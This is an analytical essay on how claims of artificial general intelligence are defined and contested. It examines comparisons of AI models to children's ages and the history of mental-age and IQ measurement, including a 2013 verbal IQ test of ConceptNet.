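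Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), accusing the essay of lowering the bar. The models of 2023 couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, and they made things up in biographies. Marcus and Davis also argued that being useful for many things isn't the same as general intelligence. Graphics chips, for example, were designed for video games and turned out to be good for training AI, but nobody calls them AGI.

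The comparison with graphics chips is weak, because somebody has to write a program for each new use of a chip, whereas a language model can attempt a new task from a plain description. The complaint about reliability was much stronger, because it showed that the 2023 models failed any definition that requires good performance as well as breadth. Marcus and Davis made another point that has held up better than their examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had said that the most important parts of AGI already existed, but nobody can know which parts are the most important until the whole thing works.

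In February 2026, four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in Nature for a more demanding standard that requires depth as well as breadth, meaning strong performance in several fields. We say that people have general intelligence even though no individual knows everything or can do every mental task, so they argue that an AI shouldn't have to be perfect or universal either. We also judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

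Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy, the second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. The best language models had reached the first two, and Chen and colleagues point out that few people reach the third. By their argument, anyone who denies that the models are generally intelligent is holding machines to a higher standard than people.

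Chen and colleagues answer several objections by comparing models with people. Language models invent facts, but people have false memories. Models have no body, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in one. If Chen and colleagues were right in February that AGI already existed, Astra can't have brought it seven months later.

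### Replies to Chen and colleagues

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in Nature and a longer one online. They argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks are easy to game and that similar answers can come from very different processes. Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway. That difference would matter in many jobs, and a test that recorded only the final rating would often miss it.

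Other parts of the reply are less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that Chen's group has abandoned the original meaning of AGI, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example. But Legg and Hutter deliberately left out how an agent gets its results, so their definition can't support the demand to look at the underlying process. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down AI's mathematical successes, partly because some of the problems were obscure. This was reasonable when they wrote it, but the objection doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is well known.

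Philosophers raised other objections in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daily Nous' summary of the Nature article. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because an enormous look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without being intelligent. A quick look is normally enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, he wrote, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing fakes. He thinks it is similarly reasonable to want more evidence of intelligence from a computer than from a person.

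Maudlin is right that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, but a look-up table doesn't explain Astra's results. Somebody would have had to enter the right moves beforehand, and ARC Prize kept the games it used for the official scores hidden from the public. Maudlin could reply that Astra uses some other unintelligent process. That is possible, but he would need to say which features make that process unintelligent, and the look-up table doesn't help with that.

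Daniel Story found an inconsistency in what Chen and colleagues say about bodies. They define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. When critics object that some of those tasks involve movement, Chen and colleagues call the objection an "anthropocentric bias", but their own definition uses humans as the standard. They could fix this by excluding tasks that need a body, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, although critics who think that perception and movement are central to intelligence would reject the new definition.

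In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, a paper later revised to answer the Nature article, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue that a series of tests is only as good as each test in it. Like Chollet, they warn that a high score may come from practice on similar material, and that we usually can't tell how much practice contributed. Their example, systems that had mastered ARC-AGI-1 but scored only a few per cent on ARC-AGI-2, is out of date. Their warning still applies to olympiad problems and professional exams, which resemble material models have seen in training.

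*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and objects more strongly to the question they ask. The slip matters because the two terms lead people to expect different things. If someone tells us that a new neighbour has general intelligence, we learn almost nothing, because nearly every adult does. If a company says it has built an AGI, investors may expect the system to replace most office workers. We can accept that a language model has general intelligence without accepting that it will do everything people expect of an AGI.

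### Essentially contested concepts

When Huang first declared AGI in March 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that recent research papers contradicted his claim and proposed new ways to measure AGI. Six months later, many scores had improved, but people were having much the same argument about Astra. This may be because AGI is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an "essentially contested concept".

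Gallie introduced the idea in 1956 to describe terms from politics, art and morality whose proper use competent people go on disputing even when they have the same facts. For example, two people may agree about every detail of how a country holds elections, runs its courts and treats its newspapers, but disagree about whether it is a real democracy. One cares most about majority rule and the other about protecting minorities. Both also know that "democracy" is a term of praise, so neither wants to give it up to the other.

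*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies this idea to AGI. It argues that "intelligence" is also a term of approval, that intelligence has many parts, that new cases can change how people use the word, and that rival groups know they are competing over it. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. One condition is that the rivals share a clear example of what they are arguing about. Chen and colleagues would offer human beings as that example, but Yann LeCun denies that even humans are general.

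The paper also examines the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds only under definitions based on performance, and fails under DeepMind's levels, the AGI score and Chollet's definition. It reaches no verdict under economic definitions, which would require evidence that AI is replacing workers. The paper attributes the disagreement to the definitions measuring different things rather than one quantity. That reason still applies, although some of the evidence is now old, particularly for Chollet's definition.

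Evidence is still useful, and better AI can shrink the disagreement even if it can't end it. Nobody calls a pocket calculator an AGI, because it fails every serious definition, but a future system could pass nearly all of them. If it could do any job, learn new skills as efficiently as a person and keep what it had learned, the remaining dispute would be with people who require a body, consciousness or a humanlike way of thinking.

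Some of the disagreement may also be ambiguity. We could test this by giving each definition its own name, such as "office AGI" for a system that does most office work and "learner AGI" for one that learns as efficiently as a person. If Brockman and Marcus then agreed about which names applied to Astra, they had only been using one word in two ways. If they still argued about which kind deserved to be called AGI, Gallie's explanation would be more plausible. Ambiguity and dispute over the label probably both play a part, because the label carries prestige and can affect contracts, investment and regulation.

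For this reason, the paper recommends checking who wrote a definition, who profits from a given verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the rules. Huang's declaration does badly on this check. According to The Next Web (2026), he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang, who had sold the chips for the data centre, agreed. OpenAI's official account did not use the term "AGI".

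### Proposals to replace the verdict

The simplest proposal is to stop using the term. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the concept of general intelligence is meaningless. He makes an exception for g, which he compares to horsepower, a useful measurement that doesn't explain how a car moves. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, would keep AGI as the name of a research area but wouldn't let a company declare that it had reached AGI. They also favour describing several kinds of intelligence, such as linguistic, musical and interpersonal, instead of a general one.

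If we dropped the word, we would still need to say what AI can do, and a replacement can have the same problems. Fletcher and Khan report that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI", which arrives when AI agents can get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by money, without the employer knowing that they are AI. This is much more precise than most definitions of AGI. But because it weights jobs by money, falling wages could change whether AI meets it, as they did in the imaginary town.

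Another option is to keep the term and state a definition with every claim. This takes almost no effort, and it would have greatly improved Huang's September post. The billion-dollar company he mentioned in March was at least a condition people could check. But a company can wait for the results and then choose a definition its model already meets. To prevent this, it would have to publish the definition and the threshold before testing the model, and let someone else run the test.

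A profile of abilities avoids a single verdict. Even Brockman described the models available before Astra as "very jagged" and superhuman at many tasks, according to R&D World. A rough profile of Astra would list its near-perfect results in mathematics and unfamiliar games and its uneven work for Epoch, and would leave lasting memory blank. An employer would learn much more from this profile than from the claim that "AGI has arrived". But to make its parts comparable, each would need a percentile of the kind Burnell and colleagues propose.

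Contracts and laws often need a yes-or-no answer, which a profile doesn't provide, but they rarely need one about intelligence in general. A hospital that wants to let an AI read X-rays can set a maximum error rate for that task, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks can set a limit on what a model may do in a hacking test.

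## Describing AI by a child's age

A profile of ten percentiles doesn't fit in a headline, and few readers could picture the system it describes. Nearly everyone has met a four-year-old, so "as smart as a four-year-old" is much easier to picture and seems to convey at once what a machine can do. But the people who made the best-known comparisons with children had very different aims, and only some of them meant to rate a machine's ability.

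### A plan for building a mind and a list of targets

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered how to program a machine that could converse like a person. He guessed that it would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years to write the program, even if they discarded nothing. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

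Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the first program could be short. Researchers would build a child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because a researcher who finds the cause of a weakness can try to fix it. Teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child, but the lessons couldn't be quite the same, because the machine might have no legs or eyes and Turing thought other children would make fun of it at school. It would also need instructions in some language, because a reward or punishment conveys very little information.

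Turing valued a child machine for what it could become, so one that couldn't learn would have been useless to him, however well it talked. By contrast, people who call GPT-3 a toddler are describing what it could do when OpenAI released it in 2020. GPT-3 didn't develop into GPT-4, which OpenAI had to train as a new model.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks set four research targets based on children's ages. *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* (Spinney) reported two of them around 2005, and *Sizing up the coming robotics revolution* (The Kurzweil Library, 2007) quotes him on all four. In an article in the special report *The Singularity* (Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues, 2008), he said any true AGI would need these capabilities. He thought a machine with all four might take 10 years, or 100.

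| Age | Ability | What a child of that age can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Recognising objects | See that a rock would make a good seat |
| 4 | Understanding language | Tell which remarks in a group conversation are for her |
| 6 | Using her hands | Tie her shoelaces and safely pick up a cat |
| 8 | Understanding people | Predict that someone who didn't see a toy change boxes will look in the wrong one |

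The examples come from a later essay by Brooks, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*. He also describes inviting a two-year-old on stage during a talk and showing her one of his keys. She had never seen that key, but she told him what it was, a little scornful that he didn't seem to know.

Brooks offered no test because he feared that researchers would learn to game any fixed one, as builders of simple chatbots had done with the Turing test. He wanted well-informed people to spend a long time with a system, and with children of the right age, and then judge whether the system was as competent as the children. His approach makes the targets harder to fake, but well-informed people who disagree have no way to settle the matter.

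Brooks gave each ability its own age, so he didn't have to assume that a machine has one age overall. This was wise, because progress has been fastest on his second target, language, and much slower on his third, dexterity. Language models now handle written language far better than any four-year-old. Robots can do some version of most physical job tasks, but mostly in limited settings, whereas Brooks wanted a robot that could enter an unfamiliar home and handle things it had never seen before.

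### A claim about what kind of being LaMDA was

Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check its chatbot system LaMDA for prejudice. He came to believe that it was conscious and said so publicly in June 2022, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). He told the Washington Post in *AI ethicists warned Google not to impersonate humans* that if he hadn't known what it was, he would have taken it for "a 7-year-old, 8-year-old kid that happens to know physics". He also said that LaMDA thought and felt like a human child, according to Prater (2022) in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*.

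This is a strange way to rate ability, because seven-year-olds don't usually know physics. Lemoine chose a child's age because he wanted people to think of LaMDA as they think of a child, as someone with feelings whom adults have a duty to protect. Althouse's *If I didn't know exactly what it was* (2022) quotes him as saying, "I know a person when I talk to it." He added that it made no difference to him whether the person had a brain or a billion lines of code.

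Even an accurate age wouldn't support his conclusion. A newborn baby would fail every item on Brooks's list, yet hardly anyone doubts that she can feel pain. No one thinks a chess computer is upset by losing, even though it can beat every adult alive. In NYU Tandon's *Google engineer believed chatbot had become an 8-year-old child*, Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at New York University, says that a superficial chat about philosophy is no better evidence of sentience than a superficial chat about films. LaMDA had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it would probably have talked about feelings whether or not it had any.

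### Forecasts in school years

By 2024, people in the AI industry were using ages to predict what would come next. On 8 June, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke to about 200 people at Dartmouth College (Golec, 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*). She introduced her comparison as a "trajectory of improvement", according to Digital Trends. GPT-3 had "maybe toddler-level intelligence", GPT-4 was more like a smart high-schooler, and the next couple of years would bring PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks". When someone asked for a date, she answered, "A year and a half, let's say" (The Decoder, *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*), which meant the end of 2025.

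Four days earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a similar sequence in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He expected another jump of the same size by 2027, which could produce models that are as smart as people with PhDs and can do an AI researcher's job.

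Sam Altman gave a third version in August 2025. BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes him saying that GPT-3 had felt like a high school student, GPT-4 like a college student and GPT-5 like "a PhD-level expert". Three people who knew OpenAI's models well had now placed GPT-3 at three different levels: nursery, primary school and high school.

These differences matter a great deal when someone extrapolates from the ages. Suppose a toddler is 2, an elementary school pupil 8, a high-schooler 16, a college student 20 and a new PhD 27. We can then use the ages each speaker assigned to GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023 to calculate how fast the models were "growing up", and estimate when they would reach 27 at that rate.

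| Speaker | GPT-3's age | GPT-4's age | Growth per calendar year | Year the line reaches 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | 2 | 16 | 4.7 years | 2025 |
| Aschenbrenner | 8 | 16 | 2.7 years | 2027 |
| Altman | 16 | 20 | 1.3 years | 2028 |

The first two dates are close to what Murati and Aschenbrenner predicted. Altman's first two ages put PhD-level AI in 2028, but he announced in 2025 that it had arrived. All three lines describe the same two models, and further testing of GPT-3 or GPT-4 would not show which line is right, because nobody had measured an age.

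Aschenbrenner's argument was more careful than extrapolating from ages alone. He estimated that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-2, and that better algorithms had made each unit of computing 10 to 100 times more effective. He projected a further gain of about 100,000 times in the two combined by the end of 2027, and concluded that models would improve about as much again as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools.

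The computing estimates are a real but rough measurement. If Aschenbrenner had called his models A, B and C instead of giving them ages, his argument that a much larger model D would be much better than C would have been just as strong. The ages add a prediction of *how good* D will be, which the computing estimates don't support.

### What the line assumes

Describing an AI model by a child's age assumes that ability has one dimension. This is roughly true for children, since a ten-year-old does nearly everything better than a five-year-old. It is also roughly true for models, since those that do well on one test tend to do well on others. But abilities that develop together in children needn't develop together in models. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics on the AGI score but zero for storing long-term memories, which every toddler does. A model that calculated like a 25-year-old and planned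 a day out like a 5-year-old would have an average age of 15, but it wouldn't be much like a 15-year-old.

*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 post, makes this objection. Its author asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401, even though the model could program and speak dozens of languages. The author couldn't imagine any upbringing that would produce a person like that. Animals are also hard to place on an intelligence scale. One reader observed that a chimpanzee would probably choose a better route through the treetops than an athletic man, and that bees can reportedly count to four or five.

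The example was out of date after about a day. OpenAI released o3, and it produced the 269 words when another reader tried it. The author replied that the particular failure didn't matter, and that it was surprising that a model could be expert at one task and hopeless at a closely related one. This still holds, since some recent models do very well on the ARC grid puzzles but can barely play the ARC games, although ordinary people can do both.

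*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises a similar scale, which runs from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. Deep Blue would be at the bottom of that scale. An age would describe it no better, because it was better than any adult at chess and worse than any toddler at everything else.

The line also relies on equal steps, but a child changes far more between 2 and 6 than an adult does between 32 and 36. Aschenbrenner treats the jump from preschool to high school as the same size as the jump from high school to a PhD. Nearly all preschoolers in rich countries reach high school by growing up and attending, while only a small minority of high-schoolers go on to a PhD, and they do so by specialising. The two jumps might be equal, but he would need a unit other than age to show it.

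Describing AI by a child's age also assumes that models acquire abilities in the same order as people. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that few high-schoolers can write a shopping list in iambic pentameter, but almost all of them know not to thicken pizza sauce with glue. Demis Hassabis made a similar complaint in February 2026, describing AI that could win gold in mathematics but miss easy sums (NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*). A person who can do olympiad mathematics has nearly always mastered arithmetic first, but a model may not have, so its success at the harder task is weaker evidence that it can do the easier one.

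Several of Kannegieter's other examples are out of date. He reported that the best AI score on the ARC grid puzzles was 43%, compared with a human average of 84%, and that GPT-4 couldn't do arithmetic with five-digit numbers. He concluded from such failures that language models couldn't reason, which is untenable after a year in which they proved famous conjectures. His claim that a single scale for people and models hides their differences holds up better. Models have closed some gaps, but those that remain don't follow the order in which people acquire skills. Astra can help to check a proof about fluid flow, but when Epoch AI gave it an experiment to run, it mistakenly reported the effect of its own badly chosen settings as a finding.

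Finally, human ages can't describe AI that is more capable than an adult, which is the range that interests forecasters. A model "aged 60" wouldn't be more capable than one "aged 30". Nothing in training makes a model stop improving at the adult level, and chess programs passed that level without slowing. Aschenbrenner's projection continues from the PhD level to superintelligence, which has no equivalent human age.

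The beginning of the line has a less obvious problem, because comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler leaves out the ability to learn. That ability was the whole reason Turing wanted a child machine. A preschooler can learn to swim, make friends, speak a second language and eventually become an AI researcher. If GPT-2 had been at that level, AGI would have arrived in 2019 by any definition based on learning, and Aschenbrenner plainly didn't believe it had. He was comparing a few of GPT-2's outputs with a few things a preschooler might produce.

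### "PhD-level"

The adult version of the label sounds more exact, because universities examine people before awarding doctorates.

In *OpenAI's Mira Murati has it all wrong*, a guest column in Dartmouth's student newspaper, Elliott wished someone at the event had asked Murati what "PhD-level intelligence" meant. He wrote that it apparently meant a higher score on 448 "Google-proof" multiple-choice questions.

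The test, called GPQA, has multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Aschenbrenner reported that people with PhDs in the relevant field got about 80%, while those with PhDs in other sciences did barely better than guessing, even after half an hour or more with Google. Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% in 2024. Aschenbrenner expected models to master the test within a generation or two, and they did. "PhD-level" therefore meant answering as many of these questions correctly as a specialist. But a high score doesn't show that a model can do the other work a doctorate requires, just as a learner driver can match experienced drivers on the theory test and still be unable to park.

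The claim had grown by the time GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* promised "expert-level intelligence" for everyone and supported this with results in areas such as coding, mathematics and health. According to Futurism, Altman called the model "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, in any area you need". He left out Murati's qualifier, "for specific tasks". No human fits Altman's description, since a PhD makes someone an expert in one small area.

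Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, tried to give the label a fair meaning in *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (Computational Complexity, 2025). He suggested it could mean being able to understand a well-presented research paper in the field, which many universities test with an oral exam. He questioned GPT-5 about two papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, a method for finding shortest routes. One paper proved that the algorithm was optimal, and the other proved that it wasn't. He found the answers a little too technical but thought GPT-5 would probably have passed.

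One reader replied that the oral exam works for people because they can't remember much material without understanding it. A model might be able to, so passing the same exam could be weaker evidence that it understands. This is a fair concern for old papers, but less so for recent ones the model hasn't seen.

Fortnow also distinguished understanding research from doing it. A doctorate requires doing it, and he hadn't got any model to do it well. Claus Wilke, quoted by FlowingData, thinks a PhD takes tenacity more than exceptional intelligence. In his view, models couldn't reflect on their own work, keep correcting their picture of a topic over time, or cope with facts that few people had ever encountered. Hassabis objected that GPT-5 had some PhD-level capabilities but didn't perform at that level "across the board" (Analytics India Magazine). People with PhDs don't either, so his objection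 counts against Altman's "expert in anything" claim but not against Murati's more modest forecast.

Models have since done original research beyond what any university would require of a student, including solving the Navier–Stokes problem, so Fortnow's main reservation no longer holds, at least in mathematics. Astra's mistake at Epoch suggests that Wilke's point about self-correction has held up better.

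FlowingData wrote that most people don't want a PhD-level assistant and would be happier with a diligent intern. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its "automated research intern" milestone. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company's coding agents could handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a human career, the internship comes before the doctorate, but OpenAI announced the PhD-level expert first and the intern thirteen months later. This was because the first label was mostly about answering questions, while the second was about completing several days' work.

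### Ages as shorthand

Aschenbrenner anticipated much of this criticism. He called comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed" but still found them informative. His defence, that the labels are rough shorthand for a real trend, has considerable merit. He, Murati and Altman disagreed about which age to assign GPT-3, but all three put the models in the same order. Someone who had never used a chatbot would have learned from any of them that the models were improving quickly at a wide range of tasks. This was true, and many experts underestimated it.

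The forecasts have also done better than their critics expected. Murati's prediction for the end of 2025 was reasonable if "specific tasks" included difficult exams. Aschenbrenner's prediction that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027 looks much less far-fetched now that OpenAI's agents do days of research at a time, although none of the models in Epoch's November test met the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

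Aschenbrenner was also partly right about "hobbling". Astra did much better on the ARC games when the software let it keep its own reasoning, so the test conditions had hidden much of its ability. But if every success is taken to show a model's true age, and every failure is blamed on something holding it back, no result could count against the age. To make his claim testable, he would have had to say beforehand which failures would disappear, and after what changes.

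A reader of the post about intelligence graphs offered another defence. He expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. A single line would then be accurate enough on a graph covering several decades, because the uneven period would be so short. This matches Geoffrey Irving's road trip analogy, in which the destination is clear from a distance and only becomes ambiguous nearby. The defence works for someone who wants to know where AI is heading over a lifetime.

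Describing a model by a child's age doesn't help someone who has to use it. A shopkeeper who hires a 16-year-old for the summer has a fair idea of what to expect. The teenager will need help with the accounts, can probably be trusted to serve customers, and will remember on Tuesday what she learned on Monday. A "high-school-level" model may do the accounts perfectly but need all of Monday's instructions again on Tuesday.

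## How an age score is calculated

Murati, Aschenbrenner and Altman gave AI models ages that they had not measured. More than a century ago, psychologists developed a way to calculate an age from schoolchildren's test results. Two groups of researchers have used versions of it on AI systems, and calculated an age of 4 for one system and 20 for another.

### Binet's mental age

In 1904, Paris decided to identify schoolchildren with learning difficulties by examining them one at a time, but nobody had a settled way of doing it. The psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon put together a series of short tests, which they revised twice. Their manual for the last version, from 1911, appeared in English as *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children* (Binet and Simon, 1915). It groups the tests by the age at which an ordinary child passes them:

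| Age | One of the tests |
|---|---|
| 3 | Point to your nose, eyes and mouth |
| 4 | Name a key, a knife and a penny |
| 6 | Count thirteen pennies |
| 8 | Count backwards from 20 to 0 |
| 10 | Say what is foolish about "I have three brothers: Paul, Ernest and myself" |
| 15 | Repeat seven digits |

Children don't generally pass all the tests up to one age and fail all the later ones, so there is no obvious age to use as the score. For example, ten nine-year-olds passed 44 of their 50 attempts at the nine-year tests and 36 of 50 at the ten-year tests, and different children failed different tests.

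Binet and Simon calculated a child's mental age by starting from the highest age at which the child passed every test, then adding a year for every five harder tests the child passed, whichever tests those were. One child in the manual passed all the tests for age 4, plus one test for age 5, three for age 6, two for age 7, four for age 8, three for age 9 and two for age 10. Those 15 extra tests added three years, so his mental age was 7.

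A different rule could have given him a very different age. He would be 4 if we counted only complete sets of tests, and 9 if we took the highest age at which he passed most of the tests. Binet and Simon warned that the result depended partly on a convention, and that talk of an eight-year-old with "the intelligence of a child of seven" could create illusions.

A child's age score also depended on which children they had tested to set the norms. They tested only ten children at each age from 3 to 6 and fifteen at each age from 7 to 12, from schools in the poorer districts of Paris. Pupils at one private school were a year and a half ahead on average, so children there typically had a mental age of 8 at about six and a half.

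### Stern's quotient and modern norms

Binet compared a child's mental age with her real age by subtracting one from the other. But being two years behind is much more serious at 4 than at 12. In 1912, the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing instead, and American psychologists multiplied the result by 100 to get rid of the decimals:

$$\mathrm{IQ} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mental age}}{\text{real age}}$$

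A four-year-old with a mental age of 2 has an IQ of 50, and a twelve-year-old with a mental age of 10 has an IQ of 83. An average child has an IQ of 100 at any age.

Modern tests keep the name and the average of 100 but no longer use the division. The examiner adds up the points to get a raw score, then looks it up in a table for children of the same age. A child whose raw score matches the average for her age gets 100, and each standard deviation above or below that average adds or subtracts 15 points.

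The same norms can still produce an age. We ignore the child's birthday and look for the age group whose average raw score equals hers. Suppose a test has these invented averages:

| Age | Average raw score |
|---|---|
| 6 | 20 |
| 7 | 32 |
| 8 | 40 |
| 15 | 68 |
| 16 | 69 |
| 40 | 69 |

Anyone who scores 32 has a mental age of 7, whether she is 5 or 11.

### What a year of mental age is worth

In the invented test, a child needs 12 more points to move from a mental age of 6 to 7, but only one more, perhaps from a lucky guess, to move from 15 to 16. The test's makers could have widened the second gap by including more questions that only teenagers can answer, so the gaps don't show that children learn twelve times as much from 6 to 7 as from 15 to 16.

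Stern, who devised the intelligence quotient, wrote in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* that the steps on a mental age scale are equal only in calendar time. He considered it meaningless to say that children advance faster or slower between 10 and 11 than between 6 and 7. Test-makers move questions from one age group to another until the average child gains exactly one year of mental age per year.

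On Binet's scale, a typical child's mental age did not always match their actual age. According to *The Significance of the Binet Mental Ages*, a 1914 article, eleven-year-olds typically had a mental age of about 10.6 and twelve-year-olds about 10.9, a difference of only about four months.

The tests were still useful. Stern reported that when American psychologists retested the same children, about half of the IQs had changed by less than five points, and only about one in 20 had changed by as much as 15. A child's standing among children her age was fairly stable and could help a school decide what to teach her, but it was a rank, which doesn't measure how far apart people are.

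The scale also has an upper limit, because average scores on these tests stop rising in adolescence. *At what Age does Intelligence cease to Develop?*, from 1926, contrasts American results that put the limit at 13 or 14 with those of Cyril Burt in London, who put it at 16. Stern's quotient therefore gives absurd results for adults. A woman whose mental age stays at 16 has an IQ of 100 on her sixteenth birthday and 40 on her fortieth.

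Another defect is that two people can reach the same mental age with different abilities. Suppose Ana and Ben both pass all of Binet's tests for age 6, and each passes five harder ones. Ana names four colours, gives the date, recites the months, repeats a list of five digits and repeats a list of seven. Ben describes a picture, spots what is missing from other pictures, explains how a fly differs from a butterfly, puts five weights in order and sees what is wrong with absurd statements. Both have a mental age of 7, although Ana has shown a good memory and Ben good reasoning.

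Real children with the same mental age can also have different strengths and weaknesses. *Binet's Error* (Anderson, 2017) cites older research that found this when comparing children with high and low IQs. Anderson argues that this is because growing up mainly improves a child's control over her own thinking, whereas children of the same age differ mainly in how fast they process information. That theory is controversial, but the finding doesn't depend on it.

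### Thurstone's objection

In 1926, the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone called mental age "a failure". His paper *The Mental Age Concept* begins by showing that psychologists were using the term in two ways. A mental age of 8 could mean the average score of eight-year-olds, or a score that people get at an average age of 8. The two definitions give different numbers.

A small invented school shows why. Ten children of each age take a test:

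| Score | Children aged 6 | Children aged 7 | Children aged 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 40 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The eight-year-olds average 40, so by the first definition a score of 40 is a mental age of 8. But the seven children who scored 40 include three seven-year-olds and have an average age of 7.6, so by the second definition the same score is a mental age of 7.6.

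Now suppose the school also tests ten nine-year-olds, and three of them score 40. The average age of the children with that score rises to 8.0. Under the second definition, the age score of every child who had already scored 40 therefore rises by about five months, only because more children took the test.

Both definitions fail for adults. If the average score is the same at every age from 16 to 40, the first definition gives that score every mental age in that range. Thurstone accepted that psychologists could fix this by always taking the lowest age. He saw no such fix for the second definition, because the average age of people with an adult score depends on how many people of each age the researchers tested.

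Thurstone proposed percentiles instead. An eight-year-old might do better than 70% of eight-year-olds and 50% of ten-year-olds. Thurstone had no objection to saying that she is as bright as an average ten-year-old, but he objected to using age as the unit of measurement. A century later, Burnell and colleagues follow the same reasoning in their plan to describe an AI by ten percentiles.

### ConceptNet 4 and the preschool IQ test

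In July 2013, the University of Illinois at Chicago announced in a press release headlined *Computer smart as a 4-year-old* that an AI system was about as smart as the average four-year-old.

The system, ConceptNet 4, was a collection of everyday facts rather than a language model. Volunteers had supplied the facts over the internet, such as that a fawn is a deer, and software from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for similarities among about 22,000 concepts. In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System’s Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues gave the system the verbal part of a standard IQ test for children aged 4 to 7. They wrote short programs that reduced each question to a few concepts and returned the system's top-ranked answer. A psychologist on the team then marked the answers using the official guide.

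The test has five verbal subtests. On each of them, the average for a child's age is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. The publisher keeps the real questions secret, so the researchers made up the examples in this table:

| Subtest | A question in the same style | ConceptNet's score, compared with four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both what? | 13 |
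| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

A score of 13 is higher than the scores of about 84% of four-year-olds, and a score of 7 is higher than those of about 16%. The usual verbal IQ combines the Vocabulary, Information and Word Reasoning scores, and ConceptNet's verbal IQ was 100.

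That number depended on two choices. The first was which subtests to use, because the rules allow an examiner to substitute one of the others. ConceptNet ranked at the 79th percentile of four-year-olds with the three most favourable subtests and at the 21st with the three least favourable. The second was what age to assign ConceptNet, because an examiner needs a child's age to look up their IQ in the tables. The researchers tried several ages. ConceptNet's IQ was 72 as a seven-year-old, 88 as a five-year-old and 100, the average, as a four-year-old, which is what "smart as a 4-year-old" means.

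Ohlsson and colleagues explicitly denied that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. They thought common sense and the large differences between its subtest scores ruled that out. Sloan said in the press release that such uneven scores in a child "might be a symptom that something was wrong".

The wrong answers were also unlike a child's. On questions the researchers wrote themselves, ConceptNet answered "box" when asked why we put on sunscreen in summer, and "refrigerator" when asked where food goes when you swallow it. They gave it three clues to an animal: the male has a mane, it lives in Africa, and it is a big yellowish-brown cat. Its top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat, whereas a four-year-old might well say "tiger" but would be unlikely to say "farm".

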